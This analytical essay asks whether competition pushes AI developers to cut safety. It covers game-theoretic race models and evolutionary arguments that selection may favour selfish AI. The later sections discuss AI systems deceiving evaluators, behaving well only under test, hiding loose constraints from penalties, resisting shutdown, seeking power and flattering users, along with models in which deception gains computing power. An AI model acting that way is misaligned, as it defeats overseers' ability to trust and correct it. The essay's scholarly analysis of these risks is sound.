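Søren Mau, a Danish philosopher, restates Marx's theory in *Mute Compulsion* (2023). The title is Marx's phrase for a kind of power that needs neither violence nor persuasion. A worker who owns no land or tools has to find an employer, even if nobody threatens her and she thinks the system is unjust. Her employer has to make a profit, whatever he thinks of the system. Mau argues that capital controls people by shaping the conditions in which they must make a living, and that competition binds capitalists as well as workers. This describes well how someone can be free to choose and still be stuck. It is less helpful for predicting what a firm will do, because firms can usually make a profit in several ways.

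Some Marxists have written about AI directly. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff ask whether AI could become a general condition of production, as electricity and transport are, and whether capitalism could eventually carry on without human workers. The book is more about labour and ownership than accidents, so it is relevant to how machines might replace people but does little to show that companies will deploy machines they believe to be unsafe.

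### Selection without motives

Armen Alchian, an economist with no sympathy for Marx, supplied the kind of mechanism that Elster asked for, at least for firms. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that nobody knows enough about the future to do this. He argued that this doesn't matter much, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

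He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the travellers will soon be, although none of them planned a route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour will now have lower costs than the others and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour even if no firm changes its methods.

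Alchian qualified this argument. To survive, a firm needs positive profits, not the highest possible profits, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. The prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection can only favor methods that somebody has tried. This would explain the potters' wasteful stoves, since a poor method puts a firm at no disadvantage if all its rivals use it too. Firms can also survive by luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped once the winner of the first toss had lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

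According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists value the article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists treat it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms differ from animals because their managers know they can change their environment. The Staffordshire potters did this when they asked Parliament to change the law for all of them.

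According to Protevi's (2016) *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, a 1994 article by Satz, a philosopher, and Ferejohn, a political scientist, argues that rational choice theories often work by describing people's situation rather than their psychology. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk, and replacing one peasant with another wouldn't change the behaviour, because those who gamble with their only harvest don't survive. Political parties are more predictable than individual voters for a similar reason, since a party that ignores what wins elections will lose them, while a voter can vote for almost any reason without personal consequences. Satz and Ferejohn think such theories, which let an outsider ignore people's motives, are "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

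Critics of structural explanation argue that only individuals act, so any real explanation must reduce to what individuals want and believe. Satz and Ferejohn accept that a structural explanation has to be compatible with some story about individuals, but they deny that such a story can replace it, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour. A party leader may move towards the centre out of ambition or conviction, and the pressure of elections explains why leaders of both kinds end up there. This seems right, but in practice outsiders can easily overestimate how constrained people are, particularly when those people say they had no choice.

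### States as competitors

Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), partly by comparing them with firms in a market. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own security. States that neglect their security suffer, and others copy the methods of the successful. Waltz thought this explained why states with very different governments and ideologies arm themselves and form alliances against the strongest power in similar ways.

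The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected in 1992 that the lack of a world government does not by itself make states treat each other as threats. They learn whom to fear from how others behave. Wendt later remarked that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Waltz himself recognised that his comparison of states with firms is weakened because states cease to exist much less often, so a badly run state can last for generations. Waltz, one of the best-known structural theorists of international politics, later wrote that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do, and that states can sometimes resist the pressure. This is much weaker than the claim that competition always wins.

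### Slack

Structural theories of competition work best when competitors have little *slack*, meaning money, time or security that they can give up without losing their place in the competition. Starving peasants have almost none, while great powers may have a lot, especially in peacetime.

A firm's profits are only a rough guide to its slack. Suppose a dish sells for 12 pence, and costs 9 pence to make with children working long hours and 10 pence without. A pottery that refuses to employ children earns 2 pence on each dish instead of 3 and survives comfortably. If its rivals cut their price to 9½ pence, it must match them and lose a halfpenny on every dish. Its costs haven't changed, but its slack is gone because its rivals used theirs to win customers. How cautious a firm can be therefore depends on how hard its rivals compete, and rivals that are short of money or content with their market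 share may not compete very hard.

A law against child labour works like a ban on lead in paint. It raises every pottery's cost to 10 pence, so none can sell at 9½ pence for long, however fierce the competition. The rules are part of the structure, just as the number of rivals is. But if foreign potters outside the law's reach can still employ children and sell in the same market at 9½ pence, British firms will be in the same position as the careful pottery was before the law.

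## When does it pay a competitor to cut safety?

A developer that releases unsafe AI might be among the victims, unlike the potters who employed small children, so even one that cares only about winning has some reason to be careful. Whether that reason is strong enough to stop it from cutting safety depends on the size of the prize, the level of danger and what the rival is likely to do. Researchers work this out using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

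### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. Each can be careful, or it can race by skipping safety work. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer that races against a careful rival wins 90 per cent of the time. A disaster destroys the prize and leaves each developer with a loss of 10. The probability of a disaster is zero if both are careful, *r* if one races and *q* if both race.

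Two careful developers can expect 5 each. A lone racer gets 9 if nothing goes wrong and −10 if there is a disaster, which averages 9(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 9 − 19*r*. The same calculation gives an average of 1 − 11*r* for its careful rival and 5 − 15*q* for each of two racers. The table gives developer A's payoff at three levels of danger.

| A's choice | B's choice | *r* = *q* = 10% | *r* = *q* = 30% | *r* = 30%, *q* = 60% |
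|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Careful | 7.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Careful | Races | −0.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Races | Races | 3.5 | 0.5 | −4 |

When the danger is 10 per cent, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B races, A gets 3.5 by racing and −0.1 by not racing. If B doesn't race, A gets 7.1 by racing and 5 by not racing. The same goes for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 3.5 each when they could have had 5 each if neither raced.

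At 30 per cent, a developer no longer gains by racing against a careful rival, and each does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 62 per cent likely to be careful, and should race otherwise.

If a second racer raises the danger from 30 to 60 per cent, A does best to take care even when B races. A will probably lose to B, but joining the race would make things worse even for A. Two developers who raced under these conditions would be making a mistake, and each would have reason to stop without a promise that the other would too.

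The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *r* passes 21 per cent, but only because the example makes a disaster exactly as bad as the prize is good. If the loss from a disaster were 90, the game would change at 4 per cent. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. This threshold is higher than 4 per cent because two sides that pause in the post's model get nothing, whereas careful developers in the example still share the prize. How much developers lose through restraint therefore depends partly on whether it delays the benefits of AI or forgoes them.

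The relation between *r* and *q* matters just as much. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's mistakes count and a second racer adds little danger. If instead each racer's system independently had a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, *q* would be 51 per cent, high enough to make caution the best response to a competitor who races.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, sets out the general form of this game and identifies five factors that favour cooperation. Developers are more likely to be careful if they trust each other to be careful, gain a lot when everyone is careful, and lose little by being careful alone. It also helps if they would gain little by exploiting a careful rival and if a race would be bad for everyone.

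A fine on racing, for example, reduces both the gain from exploiting a rival and the payoff from a mutual race. In the stag hunt, a fine of 1 would lower the trust that A needs from 62 to 40 per cent. Without a fine, no amount of trust is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. A fine above 2.1 would make care worthwhile against a careful rival, and one above 3.6 would do so against a racer.

Askell and colleagues warn that a single round of such a game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Companies that deal with each other for years can build trust and retaliate against cheats, although very rapid progress in AI might leave them little time for either. Being first may also bring no advantage, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers. If a developer that raced alone raised its chance of winning to just 60 per cent, even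 the 10 per cent case would be a stag hunt.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

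Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters. When *μ* is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. In the simplest version nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

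*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

When *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80 per cent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

More information about capability can increase the danger. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, so that skill matters more. If neither knows anyone's capability, both take full precautions. If each knows its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42 per cent. A leader that can see a rival close behind must cut its own safety until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. With a lead of *Δ*, the leader's safety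 level is then *Δ*/*e*.

There are exceptions. When enmity and *μ* are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

These results depend on the assumptions that caution always slows a team down and that teams choose once, with no chance to respond to each other. The high probabilities of disaster also depend on high enmity. A developer that would much rather see a competitor succeed than see everyone die has an enmity *e* well below 1. At *e* = 0.1 and *μ* = 1, even ten ignorant teams would take full precautions. So the model does not support the claim that competition leads to disaster regardless of what competitors want.

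### When rivals can wait and watch

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a contest between two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a version it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

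In this model, the danger is greatest when rivals are level if they are only moderately hostile or if the weaker state is far behind, because the weaker state then stays out unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is only somewhat behind will gamble on a version it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which reports an experiment with human participants, also links unsafe choices to being behind.

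Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In their two-developer example, when racing carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster, developers who trust each other are careful and there is no disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both developers race, and the overall risk rises from zero to 10 per cent. If the developers had already been racing, the same research would have cut the risk from 30 per cent to 10. Safety research can therefore increase the overall risk only if the danger was deterring at least one developer from racing.

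*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their capabilities at any speed from zero to full speed and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within the level that safety research has reached. While it is beyond that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate *β* when its rival does.

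If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the yearly risk is lower than this, restraint cannot last. A leader whose rival always races gives up more by slowing down, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits. When the risk is higher than that, the leader still does better by slowing down. Between the two thresholds, firms may settle into either racing or restraint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *α* is 30 per cent a year, *β* is 10 per cent, safety research moves at half speed and the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safe level. The firms will race if the risk is below 10 per cent a year, and racing unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium if it is above 15 per cent.

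In the middle range, a firm that wants to slow down can lose money by going first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing. Both firms would earn more if they both held back, but even this small loss leaves the leader with no reason to go first.

Secrecy has nearly the opposite effect here to the one Armstrong and colleagues found. If firms can hide new systems for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use information about rivals only to judge how much safety to cut. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to catch cheating, and AI developers could use it for both purposes.

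Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that safety research is least likely to backfire when it raises the safe level faster. This encourages restraint, because firms that wait for it to rise give up less growth. Research that makes systems beyond the safe level less dangerous encourages racing, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But the model assumes that both firms know exactly where the safe level is, whereas real developers would have to agree on it first.

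### Is it rational to launch an unsafe system first?

If the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting power over everyone else, coming second might be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a stark version of the argument for launching first. The whole world shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize, so "the rational move is to ignore the risk". By this reasoning, states would race even if the chance of catastrophe were high, because the alternative is certain defeat.

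Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version. Launching costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, in which case the leader gains *V* and the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Launching is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose *V* is 10, *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and the system has only a 20 per cent chance of being safe. The leader expects −7 and the follower −8. If *D* is 1,000, they expect −799 and −800, so launching is still better by 1. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which developers launch even though they expect a loss. This region widens as *D* grows.

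The algebra is right, but it compares going first with going second, and somebody launches an equally dangerous system in both cases. The same is true of the two-developer example when B is already racing and *r* equals *q*, so A does better by racing unless disaster is certain. If B is careful, the harm from a disaster doesn't cancel out, because A would be creating a new danger.

Tan defends the comparison by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. In their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the players choose before the race begins. Tan says cooperation becomes stable in that model once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

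Even in the middle of a race, though, a developer can seldom be sure that its rival will launch. Suppose that if the developer waits, there is some chance the rival will hold back too, in which case both get zero. With *D* at 10, waiting is better if that chance is above one in eight, and with *D* at 1,000, it is better if the chance is above one in 800. So if there is any real chance that waiting would prevent the disaster, a worse disaster makes waiting *more* attractive. The conclusion that the size of the disaster is irrelevant holds only if the rival is certain to launch and the delay would not make its system any safer. The second condition is hard to reconcile with Tan's own assumption that systems become safer as developers spend longer on research.

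The argument is stronger for a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of being safe at 30 per cent and the rival's at 20, launching before the rival does cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 70 per cent. With *D* at 1,000, waiting is better only if the rival has at least about a 13 per cent chance of holding back. In this case, a larger disaster can give the developer more reason to launch, provided it is right about its rival.

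In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions whether the situation rewards speed at all. Grace distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that reward a race. Chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for draughts, they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, AI companies' haste shows that they think speed will help them, or that they haven't thought about it, but it doesn't show that speed will help. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace pointed out that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

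The two-developer example supports the distinction. With *r* at 30 per cent and *q* at 60, developers who race hurt themselves, and someone who showed them the payoffs could stop them without a treaty. But Grace's point cannot show that AI developers are in that position, and they may be in the prisoner's dilemma instead. Grace also notes that a researcher or investor who wants fame and money may care much more than the public does about which company wins. Racing can then benefit the people who choose it even when it is bad for nearly everyone else.

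*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would bring military supremacy, a race towards it would raise the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control of the AI. States that care most about survival would then face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good reply to anyone who counts the advantage of winning but not the danger of being attacked before winning. However, it gives states a reason to hold back only if each expects the other to reason the same way.

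Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for states to choose safety over racing. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model a state can race, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, or pause to make its AI fully safe, with a lower chance of coming first. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that a joint pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. (This uses the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot.) Pausing while the other state races makes sense only if losing control is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures the states are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause only if the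 other pauses too.

If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the figure for a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Unequal states are harder to restrain. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. It would pause once the harm from losing control was about equal to the value of winning, even if the other state raced. The weaker state would keep racing until that harm reached about 3.7 times the value of winning, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

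### Which of these numbers can anyone measure?

Outsiders can count the leading developers and compare their released systems, although unreleased systems may be further ahead. Developers know how many weeks their safety tests take and could work out how much faster they would be without the tests. The history of product launches can show whether the first company to offer a new kind of AI service kept its customers. These are the quantities that matter most for commercial competition over ordinary products.

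The numbers behind the first-mover argument are much harder to find. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how much power one gives its owner or how often an unsafe one causes a disaster. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. But the model requires an estimate of the risk that racing *adds*, and a general forecast also includes the risk that would remain if everyone were careful. Enmity is hard to measure too, because it is a matter of preference and leaders have reasons to exaggerate or hide it.

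*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, externalities and the contest for the prize, and tries to estimate how much each contributes during a modelled period of very rapid AI progress. The division is useful because haste that comes only from impatience or externalities is not evidence for the race premise.

Some findings depend less on exact numbers. A smaller advantage from winning makes restraint easier in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, and less enmity never increases the danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But better information, a closer race and safer technology can each raise or lower the risk, depending on other conditions. Researchers may find it easier to study whether a second racer adds to the danger than to study most of the other questions. They could test whether systems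 from different developers fail in the same situations, and whether one developer's safeguards would contain another's mistakes.

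## Does competition favour autonomous and selfish AI systems?

In the game models, developers weigh a risk and choose whether to take it, but arguments from natural selection don't depend on anyone making that choice. Alchian made such an argument about firms, and Hendrycks makes one about both AI systems and the companies that build them. If some systems spread faster than others, most of the AI in use will eventually have whatever traits helped it spread, even if no developer wanted those traits.

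Competition may favour handing work and decisions to AI. It may also favour *selfish* AI, which deceives people, gathers power or resists being switched off. Writers often conflate these two possibilities, but a company can hand over a lot of work to systems that do exactly what it wants, so evidence that companies are delegating to AI doesn't show that the AI is selfish.

### From variation to selfishness

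The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. *Variation* means individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than one, because an army, a company and a person who wants an assistant need different things. *Retention* means each generation resembles the last. Developers adapt old models, imitate rivals and reuse training data, so even a system they train from scratch inherits traits from earlier ones. *Differential fitness* means some variants spread more than others, as popular products do.

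Web browsers meet all three conditions. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a head start by stopping users from removing it, but people abandoned it as it fell behind. Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks also lists languages, car designs and musical genres as examples, so the conditions alone do not show that AI systems will seize power. The argument therefore needs two premises about AI in particular. One is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the effect of safety measures. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

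The premise about selfishness comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. Animals mostly help others that are relatives or can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people. AI systems would not be our relatives, and once they were far more capable than we are, we would have little to offer them.

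A story of gradual delegation supports the premise about competition. A company has an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, the staff stop checking the work and just ask for a new campaign based on what has succeeded before. A system with such an open-ended task may need access to a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Rival companies do the same or lose business. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people have much less influence over what those successors are like.

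Some traits would help an AI system spread even though its users never asked for them. One is seeming useful, because companies adopt systems that only seem useful as well as those that are. Another is being tightly integrated into a company's daily operations. Such a system is inconvenient to switch off, so it is more likely than a simpler rival to be running a year later, even if it has no desire to survive.

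By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. His examples range from an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful to one that automates a task and puts someone out of work. This definition is too broad for assessing the risk of catastrophe. If any machine that replaces a worker is selfish, the claim that competition favours selfish AI adds little to the claim that competition favours automation. The dangerous cases are those in which a system deceives people or escapes their control.

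### The Price equation

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before building a model of AI evolution. In words and symbols, it is

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*).

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is how many successors a system leaves, and *F* is the average of *f*. The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more successors. The last term is the average difference in the trait between successors (*z′*) and their parents (*z*), weighted by how many successors each parent leaves.

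Suppose that half of all AI agents have loose constraints, such as an order not to get caught breaking the law, and half have strict ones. In each round the number of loose agents grows by a factor of 1.1, while the number of strict agents stays the same. *z* is 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, so its average is the loose agents' share. In the first round, *F* is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.55/1.05 − 0.5, or about 0.024. If every copy is exact, the last term is zero, and the share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. Without any agent changing, the share reaches about 72 per cent after ten rounds.

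If customers or regulators cut the loose agents' rate by 15 per cent, from 1.1 to 0.935, those agents' share falls to about 34 per cent after ten rounds. Any cut of more than about 9 per cent would make it fall.

Developers can also change the last term of the equation by retraining successors. If in every round they retrain 5 per cent of the loose agents' successors to be strict, the loose share settles at 45 per cent. If they retrain more than about 9 per cent, it shrinks towards zero.

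All this assumes that people can tell which agents are loose. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of agents are loose but hide it well enough to escape the penalty.

| Loose agents' share, starting from 50% | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72% | 99% |
| 15% cut for every loose agent | 34% | 3% |
| The same cut, but 1% of all agents escape it | 36% | 70% |

After ten rounds, a penalty that a few agents escape looks almost as effective as one that none escape. After fifty rounds, nearly all the remaining loose agents are ones that hide. Hendrycks makes the same point with Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. Tests meant to favour clean cars therefore also favoured cars that ran cleaner only while being tested.

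The Price equation is true of any population, so it can't show which traits will spread, though it can show how a small advantage accumulates. Whether loose constraints still give an AI agent an advantage after customers, courts and developers have responded depends on markets and monitoring.

### Breeding instead of evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. A breeder who decides which animals reproduce can still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, often killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding, and the result is the opposite of selfishness. Selfishness is typical of *blind* selection, in which nobody is choosing.

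On this view, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, and have some idea of what a change will do. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5 rather than leaving it to emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Unlike in most biological evolution, companies can also combine features from each other's systems, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step.

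A breeder may want a vicious dog. Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could similarly select AI for its ability to kill, and they call such a system domesticated because people would still control its reproduction. A domesticated system can therefore be dangerous, depending on what its breeders want.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argued that people choosing AI systems in a competitive market cannot freely choose the safest one, because they have to stay competitive. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and would count nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

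He is right that a competitor's choices are constrained, but his answer weakens the other half of his argument. If natural selection includes everything that customers and companies choose under competition, it also includes the processes that made aviation and nuclear power safer, two cases that Boudry and Friederich cite. That would make lions a poor guide to what it produces. Whether commercial selection produces selfish AI depends on what buyers reward and what regulators forbid.

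*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the domestication argument. It argues that people select AI for being useful to them, which makes it submissive rather than domineering. The danger, on this view, is flattery, as when a chatbot confirms a user's unrealistic beliefs and makes them more extreme. This failure would differ from the one Hendrycks fears most, but it also counts against relying on customers to select for safety, since they may choose a product because it pleases them and be worse off for it.

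Selection also happens before a product reaches any customer. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems is training, in which gradient descent adjusts a model step by step to do better on an objective. Developers choose that objective, which supports the comparison with breeding. Competing or cooperating with other adaptive agents could add pressures that no single developer has chosen.

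### What the breeder cannot see

Engineers understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large neural network. If developers don't know what they are selecting, their selection might in effect be blind. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders lacked this kind of understanding for most of the history of breeding. Farmers knew nothing about DNA and still produced the animals they wanted, although experiments sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous.

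The comparison works well for traits that show up in behaviour. A farmer can find out whether a dog bites by living with it, and the dog does not know that its future depends on how it behaves. But an AI system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfish aims came from, because an AI must already have such aims in order to hide them. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

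The first answer is correct about origins, but selection can spread a trait it did not create. In the worked case, 1 per cent of agents hid their loose constraints from the start, perhaps because of a flaw in training, and selection then made such agents more common. The second answer is stronger, because developers would have many chances to improve their tests over fifty rounds, and the calculation assumed that they never did.

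Their reply is also limited because they set aside a separate argument, that AI can be expected to seek power because staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. A system could therefore seek power without any history of natural selection, so the comparison with dogs will not reassure someone who finds this argument convincing.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. They would expect selfish traits to emerge if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power, much as a domestic animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. They would regard the result as a grave danger, and they can't rule out that a reckless person would set up such a contest or that somebody would release AI into one by mistake. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors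 instead of leaving them to chance. That would make the selection less blind, but people still wouldn't be doing the selecting.

The disagreement is partly about whether people will keep control of how AI systems reproduce. Hendrycks expects competition to make people give up control gradually, starting with advertisements and ending with the design of new AI. Boudry and Friederich think people must keep control, and they see no compelling case that market competition will breed selfish AI as long as people do.

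### Tyler Cowen asks for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion, a probability of doom above 80 per cent by Cowen's account, through verbal argument alone. Cowen wanted a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, with two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. The second is that people can set terms for those systems, as an employer does with a contract that pays for results, and would stop investing in them if they did no useful work.

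Hendrycks's paper contains part of an answer. It lists usefulness among the traits that help AI to spread, but it also lists seeming useful. Working out which trait competition favours more would take a model of the kind Cowen wanted, and researchers have since built some.

In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system gets. A system can design a successor completely unlike itself, so the population's average fitness does not have to rise. Average fitness does approach the highest reachable level if fitness has a ceiling and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which makes only exact copies.

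Harris then lets a system gain computing power in two ways, by being capable and by deceiving its human evaluators. If the two gains add together, and a system's deceptiveness doesn't affect its successors' capability, selection drives both capability and deceptiveness to their maximum. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would no longer gain computing power by deceiving people.

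This result depends on the assumption that deception always benefits the system. If an evaluator caught a system lying and cut off its computing power, deception would harm the system, and maximum deception would no longer be its best strategy. The model formalises Hendrycks's verbal argument, but it does not establish how often developers would catch a lie.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to meeting Cowen's request, because people in its model reward the AI systems that help them. A system can use a fraction *c* of its resources to help people, or it can use everything to multiply. Systems of the same family share software and hardware, so they can all fail together, which happens with probability *p* in each cycle of training and deployment. People then restore a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability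 1 − *s*. The family may also be able to restore itself, and *h* is its capacity to do so as a fraction of the human capacity.

If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. (It cannot exceed 1.) Helping people works like insurance. It slows a family's growth in normal times but brings aid after a disaster.

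With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a service that uses 5 per cent of a system's resources, selection favours helpful behaviour 40 per cent of the time if people always recognise the helpful systems and the family can't restore itself. The figure drops to 28 per cent if *s* is 90 per cent. It reaches zero once the family's capacity to restore itself is about 23 per cent of the human capacity. This reason for AI to help people would therefore disappear before AI was fully independent of them.

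Everyday rewards greatly change the result. With *s* still at 90 per cent, a reward worth 6.25 per cent of a system's normal growth offsets the growth it loses by providing the service, and selection then favours helpful behaviour all of the time. This supports Cowen, because customers already pay for AI that does what they ask, and the reward for behaviour they can see therefore probably exceeds the loss.

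But if people reward helpful and unhelpful systems equally, selection favours systems that give no help. This is true even if help makes humanity richer and better able to support AI, because the unhelpful families of systems share in the benefit. Checking also takes resources, and people who don't check can benefit from other people's checking. Lo and Zhao find that the habit of checking may therefore die out. Strong penalties can also backfire when evaluation is imperfect, because systems may do better by appearing to comply.

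Their model shows that Cowen's objection and Hendrycks's worry can both be right under different conditions. Competition can favour helpful AI while people can recognise it and AI depends on their support, but it can stop doing so when either condition fails. The model does not estimate any of its quantities for real AI.

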